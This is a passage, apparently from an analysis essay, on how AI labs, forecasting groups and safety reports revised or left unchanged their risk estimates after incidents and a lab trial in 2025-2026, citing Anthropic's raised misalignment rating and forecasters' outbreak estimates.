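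Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August and cited the incidents in its report, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, which is consistent with following the evidence.

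Some forecasters also lowered their estimates of one risk after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues report that 65 of the original 77 people again estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The size of this drop seems about right for a trial that tested one obstacle among many, with models that were already out of date.

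Other statements were not revised. Before 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, so they could not have taken July's events into account. The institute was still quoting that figure in September, two months after the breach. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is also still in print, including its sentences about what "current" systems can't do. When that edition came out, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".
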